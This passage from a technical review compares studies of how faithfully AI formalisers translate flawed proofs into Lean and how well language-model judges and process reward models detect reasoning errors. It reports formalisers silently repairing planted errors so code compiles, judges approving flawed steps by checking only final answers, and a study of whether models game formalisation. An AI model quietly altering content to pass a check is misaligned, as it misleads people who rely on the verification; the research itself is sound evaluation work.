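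| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 / 14.2 | 23.3 / 26.9 | 4.1 / 6.3 | 8.3 / 4.1 | 21.4 / 36.5 |
| ProofBridge | 78.6 / 57.4 | 80.0 / 70.8 | 39.4 / 41.4 | 44.9 / 41.4 | 13.6 / 27.7 |
| ProofFlow | 52.8 / 49.3 | 64.8 / 57.7 | 32.6 / 24.4 | 27.0 / 20.2 | 28.6 / 32.9 |

Every system followed edits in the statement more often than the same kinds of edits in the proof. In one MATH-500 solution, the edited proof rewrites 4 as 5² instead of the original 2², but ProofBridge still wrote 2² in Lean.

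For most systems, the percentages for edits in the proof are calculated from a minority of the outputs. Gemini's 4.1% for numbers in miniF2F proofs is 3 faithful outputs out of 73, and in the other 168 cases the judge found neither the old number nor the new one. Often the system had finished the proof with one of Lean's automatic commands, which does the calculation without writing the number down. Such outputs don't help anyone check the English proof, because Lean has checked a different argument.

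Despite these figures, the systems may be able to copy errors, because Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that compiles and gave no instruction to keep mistakes. In their example, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the 14 is changed to 16. A Lean proof that tries to derive 2x = 16 from the first equation won't compile, so a system can't both follow the text and produce working code. Deletions create the same conflict, since Lean requires a proof of every claim. The researchers acknowledge that prompts or training that reward keeping gaps and errors might change the results.

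There is some evidence that a model trained to translate proofs follows the text more closely than one trained to find them. The researchers built their version of ProofBridge by further training the smallest model in the table, Kimina-Prover 1.7B, on examples of translated proofs. Before this training, the model followed 4% to 8% of the identifiable number and symbol edits in proofs. Afterwards it followed 39% to 45%, so it still reverted more than half. The difference remains large when unclear outputs are included. For number edits in miniF2F proofs, faithful outputs rose from 3 to 56 out of 241.

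The ranking is different for deletions, with Kimina-Prover 1.7B first. But about two thirds of its faithful outputs had an empty proof, which preserves the gap in the argument only because it leaves out the rest of the argument too. Without these outputs, its rates fall to 12.9% and 39.6%.

### Reliability of the labels

The judge that assigned the labels was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family as one of the systems tested. For numbers and symbols its task is simple, because it only has to find the value in the right place and copy it. Its label matched the value it had copied in 96.7% of 16,212 cases, and the passage it quoted appeared in the Lean code in 99.8%. Neither check would detect a label based on the wrong occurrence of a number, but one of the researchers also read 150 labels, including 50 on deletions, and found only two that looked doubtful.

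The same judge's answers to a separate question support the low rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge compared the whole Lean theorem with the English statement and found a match for 82.0% of Gemini's outputs on the original miniF2F problems, but for 28.2% when the statement contained an edited number. On MATH-500, the match rate fell from 81.4% to 19.8%.

### Rewording and chance

Gui and colleagues also had language models rewrite each theorem and proof in four other ways without changing the mathematics. The share of fully correct translations never exceeded 26.4% for any system, and it varied with the wording. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for example, went from 1.2% on the original miniF2F texts to 12.7% on one set of paraphrases.

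Most of the disagreement between single outputs is due to chance. The systems generate text partly at random, so the same input can yield a correct translation once and a wrong one the next time. With ProofBridge on miniF2F, two outputs disagreed about 18.4% of the time when the input text was the same and 20.1% of the time when the wording differed. This small increase from changing the wording was statistically clear in five of six comparisons.

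Cornish and colleagues removed this randomness for the specialised formalisers by always taking the most probable next token. But a formaliser can still react to a harmless change in its input. When Kimina makes x a real number for a valid step and a natural number for its corrupted copy, the error may have caused the change, but a harmless edit might have had the same effect. FaithformBench compares each valid step only with a corrupted copy, not with a second valid version, so a single pair can't show whether Kimina was responding to the error.

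### Gemini 3.1 Pro in the two studies

Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well in one study and badly in the other. On FaithformBench, it was one of the two most faithful formalisers and rarely turned a false step into a provable theorem. With edited theorem statements, it restored the original in 73.1% to 85.8% of the identifiable outputs, far more often than any other system. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

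| | FaithformBench | Edits to statements |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a single step with its premises | a theorem and its complete proof |
| Output | a statement that ends in "sorry" | a statement with a proof |
| Instruction | copy errors exactly | write Lean that compiles |
| Counts against the system | the prover proves the translation of a corrupted step | the original value appears in place of the edited one |
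| Denominator | all corrupted steps | outputs with either the original or the edited value |

The denominators explain only a small part of the gap, since Gemini reverted 53% to 73% of all statement edits even when the unclear outputs are counted. The different criteria don't explain it either, so Gemini did behave differently. FaithformBench would miss a restored claim if the prover failed to prove it, so a low FPR could in principle hide many reversions. But the prover refuted more of Gemini's translations of corrupted steps than any other general-purpose model's. A translation that restored the valid claim would normally be true, and Lean's kernel would then reject any attempt to refute it.

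The instructions are a likely reason. An edited theorem is often false, and a false theorem has no proof, so the surest way to produce Lean code that compiles is to restore the original. Gemini's results fit this. Its code compiled for 58.0% of the original MATH-500 problems and for 63.7% of those with an edited number in the statement. The second figure would probably have been much lower if Gemini had kept the edits. In FaithformBench, by contrast, "sorry" takes the place of the proof, so code with a false statement can still compile.

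The input also revealed the original statement. Gui and colleagues changed only one spot, so an edited statement was followed by a proof of the original. Suppose the theorem says 2x + 3 = 18 and the proof below it works from 2x + 3 = 17 to x = 7. A careful reader would take the 18 for a misprint. Gemini may also have memorised some of the problems, which have been public for years, and Gui and colleagues suspect that it recalled or re-derived the originals. A single corrupted step offers fewer such clues.

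The request for compiling code can't be the whole explanation, because the four repurposed provers translated the same edited texts and kept 45% to 90% of the identifiable statement edits. Perhaps they didn't notice that anything was wrong. If so, this resembles Goedel's position among the specialised formalisers, where a more capable model has more opportunities to repair an error. Without instructions, a capable model may repair errors that a weaker one copies without understanding.

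A model that writes the statement and the proof together might also adjust the statement until it can prove it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems by comparing joint generation with a pipeline that separates the two tasks, and found no evidence of systematic gaming in joint generation. This makes the combined task less likely to be the cause of silent corrections on its own, although a model would have less reason to change anything in logic problems where the statement and proof don't conflict.

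A direct test would run Gemini on the edited theorems with the FaithformBench instructions, and on FaithformBench without them. Until that is done, Gemini's low FPR is a measurement of the model and prompt together. A developer who gives the same model an ordinary request for Lean code shouldn't count on an equally low rate.

Neither study covers the newest models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released successors to the models that Cornish and colleagues tested. These may more reliably follow an instruction to preserve errors, but they are probably also better at spotting errors to repair, so it isn't obvious whether they would do better.

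## Experiments on verifiers that read natural language

When a verifier reads the text of a step directly, its mistakes cannot come from a formaliser or prover. Valid and corrupted steps are just as good for testing it, and the test is simpler because each verdict is either right or wrong. Researchers have tested language-model judges and process reward models this way.

### Single steps with unedited controls

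The experiment closest to FaithformBench is in *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026). Its valid steps come from PRM800K, which has human labels for single steps. Mittal and Arike selected 450 solutions of at least five steps, with every step labeled 1, which avoids the doubtful zeros. In each solution, they had a language model rewrite one step from the middle so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. Three judges then received the earlier steps and the rewritten one, and decided whether it followed.

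As a control, each judge also received the original step in the same context. Mittal and Arike call the rejection of a correct step a false positive, so the table swaps their labels.

| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected the largest share of corrupted steps, but the control with valid steps shows that much of this success came from a general tendency to reject. Mittal and Arike subtract the share of valid steps rejected from the share of corrupted steps rejected, which gives 81.6 points for o4-mini, 71.3 for GPT-4.1 and 65.1 for DeepSeek-V3.1. This difference weights the two errors equally, so a developer who mainly wants to keep bad steps out might still choose DeepSeek-V3.1.

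The test itself may cause some of the false negatives. The published prompt has a slot for the earlier steps but none for the problem, and under its instructions the judge should accept a step only if the context contains everything needed to derive it. A valid step that uses a condition from the problem will therefore look unsupported. FaithformBench may have the same weakness.

Some of the false positives are doubtful too. One of the sample edits changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". The new step probably computes the wrong quantity for the problem, but the calculation is correct, so a judge that accepts it has not accepted an invalid step. Mittal and Arike report no human check of the rewritten steps. They note that all three judges rejected 79.8% of them, but this evidence is a little circular because the steps are supposed to test the judges.

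The control also limits how many of the rewrites could still be valid. DeepSeek accepted about 70% of the valid originals and 5.3% of the rewrites. If it accepts still-valid rewrites as often as it accepts originals, at most about 7.5% of the rewrites can be valid. Still-valid rewrites could therefore explain all of DeepSeek's false positives, but less than half of GPT-4.1's.

The errors that o4-mini missed were often in steps with few mathematical symbols. A judge can catch a wrong product by recalculating it, but it has less to check when the error is a claim in words.

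### Noticing an error and finding it

In a second task, the judges received a whole solution and had to name the first step that did not follow, or report that there was none.

| Judge | Reports an error in a corrupted solution | Names the corrupted step | Reports an error in an unedited solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

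GPT-4.1 reported an error in more than half of the solutions that had none, so some of its alarms on the corrupted solutions were probably false alarms about other steps. The first column, which suggests that the judges miss about one error in ten, may therefore understate the miss rate. Naming the right step is stronger evidence that a judge found the error, because a random choice among the thirteen steps of a typical solution would rarely be correct.

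A longer text offers more chances for a false alarm, so the high rates in the last column don't have to mean that the judges check steps less accurately in whole solutions. A judge that wrongly rejected 10% of valid steps, independently of each other, would report an error in about 75% of flawless thirteen-step solutions. A false negative rate for solutions is therefore not comparable with one for steps.

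When the judges picked the wrong step, they tended to pick one too early in the solution. Mittal and Arike suspect that a judge stops at the first step that looks wrong. The missing problem text could also contribute, since the opening steps usually rely directly on the problem.

Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate the completeness of what remained from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, where 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present. The reference ratings, which GPT-4.1 gave with access to the original solution and the deleted steps, averaged 2.2. The judges' ratings suggest that they easily overlook a gap, but the ratings can't be converted into a false positive rate, because they aren't verdicts and every remaining step may still be valid.

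### Process reward models and PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, also started from correct PRM800K solutions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions to contain errors of a particular kind, on average in two of thirteen steps. PRMBench has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels, and the steps labelled correct serve as controls. There are nine categories:

- redundant steps and circular reasoning
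- claims that contradict established facts, contradict another step, borrow a rule from a domain where it doesn't hold, or state a falsehood with great confidence
- missing conditions, and statements subtly altered to mislead
- alternative correct solutions, which contain no errors and show whether a verifier accepts an unfamiliar route.

The main metric, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. An F1 score combines the share of a verifier's reports that are right with the share of cases it finds. People scored 83.8, and random guessing gives 50. The best models, o1-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, though o1-mini was run on only a sample of the test.

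Unlike PRMScore, a verifier's separate accuracies on correct and incorrect steps show which kind of error it makes, and they convert directly into error rates. The table combines figures from Song and colleagues with later ones from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026).

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
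| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 87.0% | 5.0% | 54.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% | 60.0 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.6% | 65.5 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 (thinking) | 50.2% | 11.0% | 68.8 |

The first three process reward models accept nearly every correct step and most of the wrong ones. GenPRM instead rejects almost half of the correct steps. Gemini has a higher PRMScore than GPT-4o but accepts more of the wrong steps, so ranking by PRMScore would mislead a developer who cares most about false positives.

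However, the false positive rates are too high by this text's definition. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps do not affect correctness, and circular steps can be valid too. The counts in the paper imply that about 27% of the steps labelled as errors fall into these two categories. If each model accepted all of those, Gemini would still have accepted about 31% of the other wrong steps, and Qwen-PRM-7B about 58%. So at least the process reward models remain biased towards acceptance after this correction.

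GPT-4o's edits were also less reliable than the corruptions in FaithformBench. Volunteers checked 10% of the solutions and found the edit correct in just over 92% of them.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, because even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, and a model trained to predict each label separately becomes biased towards "correct". Their alternative, PRISM, trains a model on pairs of steps that continue the same solution, and rewards it for scoring the correct step above the incorrect one. This reduced the false positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. They consider false positives the more harmful error, because accepting an incorrect step can misdirect a search, while rejecting a correct one only makes it take longer.

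PRISM's training pairs and the solutions that GPT-4o edited for PRMBench both come from PRM800K, which may explain part of the improvement. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison for this reason.

The 68.8 is a record from early 2025, and none of the general-purpose models in the table is current. *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies the same metric to medical reasoning, where GPT-5.4 scored 75.4. The two benchmarks contain different problems, so the 6.6-point difference does not measure progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.8 on both, which is weak evidence that they are about equally hard, since it is only one model.

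### Corrupting the reasoning and the answer separately

A judge that reads a whole solution can reach a verdict without checking the steps, by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers. This shortcut works well on ordinary data because solutions with bad reasoning often end in a wrong answer. High accuracy on such data therefore doesn't show whether the judge checked the steps.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* separates the two possibilities for CoT-Pass@k, a metric whose meaning depends on the judge. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k also requires a judge to approve the reasoning, so that lucky guesses don't count. The audit used 720 solutions that two small Qwen models wrote for competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Each solution appeared in an unedited version and four corrupted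 ones. Three judges read every version three times, and the majority decided.

The table gives the share of solutions that each judge accepted.

| Version | Final answer | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | right | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed in the middle | right | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | right | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
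| Only the final answer changed | wrong | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Final answer changed wherever it occurs | wrong | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

Putting a wrong number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to how often the judges rejected it, although it should have if they were checking the steps. For this error, the false positive rate therefore equals the acceptance rate for unedited solutions, and the verdict gives no information about whether the error is present. Changing only the final answer, which leaves the reasoning intact, lowered V4-Flash's acceptance rate by 75 points and Qwen3.6's by 64.

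The last row shows that V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more solutions when the answer was changed throughout than when it was changed only at the end. Changing it throughout damages more of the reasoning, so a judge that followed the mathematics should accept fewer of these solutions. This rules out the explanation that the two judges check the steps but miss small errors. Apparently, the wrong answer's agreement with the text before it affected their verdicts more than the calculations did. R1-distill, the judge used in the work that introduced CoT-Pass@k, doesn't fit this pattern. It accepted most solutions of every kind, including 71% of those with a wrong answer at the end of correct reasoning.

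Here the unedited solutions show whether the judges detect errors, as well as how strict they are. A judge that accepts 93% of corrupted solutions could be lenient but still detect some errors. It is clear that this judge detected nothing only because it also accepted 93% of the same solutions without the error. The comparison is also precise because both rates come from the same 720 solutions. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the true difference between the rates is probably no more than 1.5 points in either direction.

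Requiring a unanimous vote made Qwen3.6 stricter but no better at telling unedited solutions from solutions with a changed number. Its acceptance rate fell from 97.8% to 81.2% for unedited solutions and from 98.2% to 81.0% for solutions with a changed number.

The conversion into error rates is only approximate. The unedited solutions have the right answer, but nobody checked their steps, and ProcessBench showed how often such solutions contain a mistake. Some of the 7.1% that V4-Flash rejected may therefore contain real errors. Nobody checked by hand whether each changed number mattered to later steps, either. Outside the Portuguese exams, the typical solution had at least 12,000 tokens, and a wrong digit in an abandoned attempt has little effect on the rest. A judge could dismiss it as a slip, although the prompt asks for calculation errors even when the final answer is right.

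These doubts apply more to the second row of the table than to the last, and they don't change the judge's measured effect on the score. At 64 attempts per problem, adding the judge lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points for older models and only 4.1 points for newer models, whose correct answers it nearly always approved.

### Newer judges and flawed solutions with right answers

The judges in the audit were open-weight models, well below the strongest available. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine stronger judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on a similar question. They took model solutions to school and competition problems and made the reasoning flawed without changing the answer. To do this, they left out a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a language model write a circular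 argument. The judges graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as a rejection.

The judges also graded two sets of control solutions. Every judge gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the correct solutions, so false negative rates were at most 9.5%, and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right, the false positive rate was 16.6% for Claude Fable 5 (the lowest of the nine judges), 48.4% for GPT-5 and 74.8% for o1.

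Newer judges are thus clearly better, but the gap between the two kinds of flawed solution remains. In four smaller models whose internal states are accessible, Sun and colleagues replaced the activations produced by the right answer with those produced by a wrong one. This reversed many of the verdicts, which is more direct evidence that the answer influences how the models judge the reasoning.

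The study also tested 195 people on an easier set of problems. They accepted 25.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers and rejected 16.9% of the correct solutions. They did only slightly worse on the flawed solutions than when they solved problems themselves.

Judges did worst on solutions with a deleted step, where people were also close to guessing. Since the remaining steps can still be valid, these cases are weak evidence of how a step verifier would perform. One of the published examples is debatable for another reason. The problem is to find the number of trucks among 60 vehicles when there are twice as many cars as trucks. The "circular" solution justifies the answer 20 with invented principles, but it also includes the fact that 20 and its double add up to 60. GPT-6 Astra dismissed the principles as unnecessary and gave full marks. Another model classified this as a rationalisation,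 although the condition is correct and determines the answer.

### Choosing the better of two Lean proofs

All of these studies depend on somebody's judgement that a corrupted text is really wrong. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, avoid this by using proofs written in Lean. The judges read the proof as text and may not run it, while the researchers can run it and know the right verdict. The benchmark has 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect proof for competition problems, with fifty pairs for each of five strategies:

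1. a small change to a correct proof, such as a reference to the wrong premise
2. a failed proof by another model, with comments that defend it
3. Python code in place of a proof
4. a new proof with typical mistakes
5. a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

Claude Opus 4.5 generated the material for all five. Outside the Python code, Lean confirmed that each incorrect proof fails, so the contamination rate there is zero by construction. But the theorem in each pair is still true, and a proof can fail over a technicality that a mathematician would ignore. Only the first strategy matches the design in which each valid item has a corrupted copy.

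The benchmark has two versions, both of which measure how often a judge prefers the correct proof. In the pointwise version, the judge scores each proof separately and must give the correct one the higher score. In the pairwise version, the judge sees both proofs at once and must pick the correct one in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with 70.1% pointwise and 59.8% pairwise.

Subtracting either figure from one doesn't give a false positive rate. A judge that gave every correct proof 9 points out of 10 and every incorrect one 8 would rank all pairs correctly, but a verifier that used these scores and accepted any proof with at least 7 points would have a false positive rate of 100%. With a threshold of 8.5, it would make no errors. A verifier that sees one step at a time needs a threshold, which a ranking doesn't provide.

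Even if the judge gives only two scores, accept and reject, the accuracy doesn't determine the error rates. The correct proof scores higher only if the judge accepts it and rejects the incorrect one. An accuracy of 70% could mean 30% false positives and no false negatives, the reverse, or some of each.

The chance baseline is also different in the pairwise version. A judge that flips a coin each time will be right in both orders for only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first proof will score zero. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose correctly 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so its score of 9.4% mostly reflects a bias toward the first proof. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% and 69.7% of the time, respectively, and the average of those two rates, 77%, is the better figure to compare with a coin's 50%.

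The total also combines very different tasks. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, recognised the Python code in every pair but chose correctly in only 2% of the pairs with long incorrect proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest published score on small changes to correct proofs, 46%, though with fifty pairs the margin of error is about 14 points.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's poor judgement of proofs did no damage in FaithformBench, where Lean's kernel did the checking.

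### Compared with pipelines that formalise the step

A judge that reads text avoids two failures that are common on difficult mathematics, Lean code that doesn't compile and proofs that the prover fails to find. But it doesn't always reach a verdict. In the CoT-Pass@k audit, 8.5% of Qwen3.6's judgements and 16.5% of R1-distill's ended without one, some because the model reached its length limit. R1-distill's verdicts were also inconsistent, disagreeing in 22% of cases when it judged the same unedited solution three times.

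Judges make a mistake that resembles silent correction. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example from a logic puzzle in which a step concludes "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" but doesn't cite the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, and the language-model judges accepted it, presumably because they supplied the rule themselves. (If the rule is one of the puzzle's premises, as its number suggests, the judges have a case. The step is then badly documented but valid.)

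A formaliser can make the same repair by adding the missing rule to the theorem as a premise, but the addition then appears in the Lean code, where a person or a program can find it. Anyone who doubts the formaliser's verdict only needs to compare the theorem with the step, whereas anyone who doubts a judge's verdict has to check its whole explanation, and Sun and colleagues found explanations that defended flawed reasoning.

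The error rates don't establish which approach is more accurate, because judges' false positive rates vary widely with the test and FaithformBench uses different steps and a different kind of corruption. The judges' rates range from about 5% for single rewritten steps to 98% for one wrong number in a long solution. FaithformBench's 12,784 pairs would allow a fair comparison if the judges received each step alone. The three models that checked the corruptions instead saw the original next to the corrupted copy, which makes the error much easier to find.

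## What happens with errors nobody planted

The errors in FaithformBench are all planted. In use, a verifier faces natural errors, which people and models make without being asked to. If natural errors are harder to notice or to translate than planted ones, the rates in the previous sections are too optimistic. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises this doubt about PRMBench, since errors that a language model injects may not represent those that models make on their own.

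### Students' mistakes in a Lean-based checker

The closest study to FaithformBench that uses natural errors is *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking proofs by undergraduates in a linear algebra course. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of one. Language models split it into small steps, write each claim as a Lean theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, and then try to prove the theorem. Another model translates the theorem back into English without seeing the student's text, so the student can compare what Lean checked with what they meant.

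In 23 observed sessions, students submitted 137 proofs. Experts who knew the course judged 1,038 steps correct and 117 incorrect, and found 4 too ambiguous to judge. They also judged whether the system had handled each step faithfully.

| | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful translation | 18 of 1,038 (1.7%) | 22 of 117 (18.8%) |
| Faithful translation, wrong verdict | 40 of 1,020 (3.9%) | 1 of 95 (1.1%) |

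Twelve of the unfaithful cases have the same cause. The student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose (the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns), so the step multiplied two matrices whose dimensions don't fit together. Lean treats the dimensions as part of a matrix's type, so a faithful translation of this step fails to compile, rather than compiling as a false theorem. When compilation failed, the system used the compiler's feedback to try again. Only a version that repaired the student's mistake could compile, so the formaliser repaired it, even though it had been prompted to preserve the student's meaning, right or wrong.

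This loop can't explain the candy example, because a faithful translation of it compiles. But any pipeline that retries until the code compiles, as *Safe* does up to three times, could repair an ill-formed step. Showing the user the compiler error instead would have revealed the missing transpose.

In both LeanSide and FaithformBench, the formaliser is much more likely to mistranslate an invalid step than a valid one. This is good evidence that silent correction isn't just a side effect of planting errors. The sizes of the effect aren't comparable, though, because LeanSide's 18.8% includes every unfaithful translation, whether or not it produced a true theorem. That figure also has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, even if we treat the 117 steps as independent. The experts also counted some mathematically valid steps as incorrect because the steps' level of detail didn't fit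 the course's grading scheme.

Guo and colleagues judged the system's verdicts only for faithful translations. If Lean had proved all 22 unfaithful translations of incorrect steps, the overall false positive rate would be 23 out of 117, or 20%. If it had proved none, the rate would be 1%. Lean must have proved some, because students discovered mistakes by noticing that a verified claim differed from what they had written. Nearly all the risk of a false positive came from the translation, since only one faithfully translated error got through. The system had treated that step as a repetition of a known fact and therefore didn't check it.

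The other main cause of unfaithful translations was vague writing, which the formaliser turned into a stronger claim than the student had meant. Students also left out details that a human reader would fill in. A student might write P = UΣV without saying that the letters stand for matrices, and the formaliser could then treat them as real numbers. This can cause the system to reject a valid step. Guo and colleagues counted such cases as wrong verdicts but acknowledge that one could also call them unfaithful translations.

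One student read the comments in the Lean code and found that a verified step was true only because it reduced to 0 = 0. The verification was empty in the same way as GPT-5.2's theorem that 12 = 12, but nobody had planted an error in this step.

### One method on both kinds of error

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Veracity Search on corrupted solutions and on ones a model had written unaided. The method marks each step as true or false, starting with a guess and flipping one mark at a time. It tends to keep a flip if a language model then assigns a higher joint probability to the marks and the correct answer. It therefore needs the correct answer, which a verifier usually doesn't have in practice.

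Kim and colleagues planted errors in logic puzzles and common-sense questions by negating each statement with a probability of one half. Some of the negated statements are clumsy, such as "Not true: The Blue Ridge Mountains extend through Virginia." For the natural errors, a small Qwen model generated the solutions and GPT-4.1 labeled which steps were wrong. The table gives the share of steps that each method marked correctly. The results for corrupted solutions come from a Qwen model of the same size.

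| Task and method | Corrupted solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Veracity Search | 91% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles, simple prompt | 59% | 74% |
| Common-sense questions, Veracity Search | 94% | 86% |
| Common-sense questions, simple prompt | 52% | 59% |

Natural errors don't seem harder to detect than planted ones here, except for Veracity Search on common-sense questions, where the score drops. That drop is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 86% for what seems to be the same test on corrupted solutions.

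But the two columns are hard to compare. About half the steps in the corrupted solutions were wrong, so a method that accepted every step would score about 50%. If fewer of the model-written steps were wrong, the same method would score higher without being any better at finding errors. This could explain why the simple prompt improved. The scores also combine false positives and false negatives, and the labels for the natural errors came from another model and may be wrong. Kim and colleagues call the results on natural errors preliminary.

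A smaller experiment in the paper shows that the position of errors can matter as much as their origin. Using the simple prompt and the same type of corruption, a somewhat larger Qwen model correctly marked 86% of steps when all the negated statements were in the first half of a logic puzzle's solution, and 68% when they were in the second half.

### A model's own errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a much larger gap. They were training models to correct their own errors while solving a problem, not to verify someone else's steps. But a model has to recognise an error before it can correct it, and they measured how often the models recognised errors.

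Wu and colleagues trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and to Sudokus on a 4 × 4 grid. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. For the test, they cut off a solution right after its first error and let the model continue. The error was either planted or came from a version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions.

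| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Model's own errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

One might suspect that the planted errors were simply of the wrong kind. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues ruled this out. They took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for each affected step. In at least 95% of cases, one of the planted errors matched the natural one exactly. (They did not do this for Sudoku, where the gap was largest.)

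A more likely explanation is that the same wrong number is harder to notice on a step the model itself gets wrong. A planted error falls on a random step, which the model can often calculate correctly, so it can notice the wrong result. When the model checks one of its own errors, it may repeat the faulty calculation and get the same result. Qwen2.5's results on multiplication fit this explanation. It corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the wrong step.

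These models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned to recognise errors from planted examples, so the size of the gap would probably be different for a large judge. Wu and colleagues also did not count how often the models reported an error in a correct step. But the explanation applies to any judge that resembles the model whose work it checks, so a test with random planted errors could seriously underestimate how often such a judge misses natural ones.

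The effect could be the opposite in a pipeline that uses Lean. A formaliser that itself computes 2 × 54 as 118 would copy the error into the theorem instead of correcting it, and the prover could then refute it. Silent correction requires at least implicit knowledge of the right answer, so it might be less common for errors that the formaliser would make itself. None of the studies here tested this.

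### Errors in olympiad proofs

Pandit and colleagues collected natural errors from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, some of the strongest models of 2025. They gave the models eighty problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and kept 200 solutions. Experts labelled 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct and the other 780 incorrect. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

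Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges and process reward models on these steps. For each they report the mean M and the harmonic mean H of two accuracies, one on correct steps and one on incorrect steps. The product of the two accuracies is M × H, so we can recover them:

- accuracies = M ± √(M² − M × H)

For GPT-4.1, M is 56.17 and H is 24.66, which gives accuracies of 98% and 14%. The formula doesn't show which one is the accuracy on correct steps, but Pandit and colleagues report that weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1 therefore had a false negative rate of about 2% and a false positive rate of about 86%. If the higher accuracy is also the one on correct steps for the stronger judges, the false negative and false positive rates were about 6% and 21% for GPT-5, and about 3% and 48% for o4-mini.

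In another task, the verifiers had to name the first incorrect step in a solution or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike gave two of the same judges a similar task with planted errors, so we can compare the results. The figures for natural errors come from the same formula and assumption.

| Judge | Finds the planted error | Finds the first natural error | False alarm, planted test | False alarm, natural test |
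|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 12% | 55% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 68% | 42% | 40% | 7% |

Here a false alarm means reporting an error in a solution that has none. Both judges found fewer of the natural errors than of the planted ones, but they also raised far fewer false alarms, so they were more inclined to accept any solution. The false alarm rates on the planted test may have been high partly because it left out the problem statements.

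The difference can't all be attributed to planting, because the planted errors were in solutions to MATH problems, which are much easier than recent olympiad problems. Difficulty can matter a lot even when all the errors are natural. When asked to find the first error, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, neither of which contains planted errors. Testing a verifier on natural errors may therefore still give unrealistic results if the errors come from easier problems or weaker models than the verifier will face.

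### Natural errors in logical deductions

Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, combined planted and natural errors in a collection of 5,194 steps. They planted errors in correct proofs totalling 3,042 steps by negating a statement, deleting a premise or inserting an irrelevant sentence. The other 2,152 steps, which they labelled by hand, come from solutions by Mixtral and two Llama models. About 41% of these were invalid.

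The two kinds of error are hard to compare in this collection because they come from different sources of problems. The planted errors are in ProofWriter and EntailmentBank, and the natural ones are in ProntoQA and FOLIO. If a verifier did worse on the natural errors, the reason could be that FOLIO uses more varied language.

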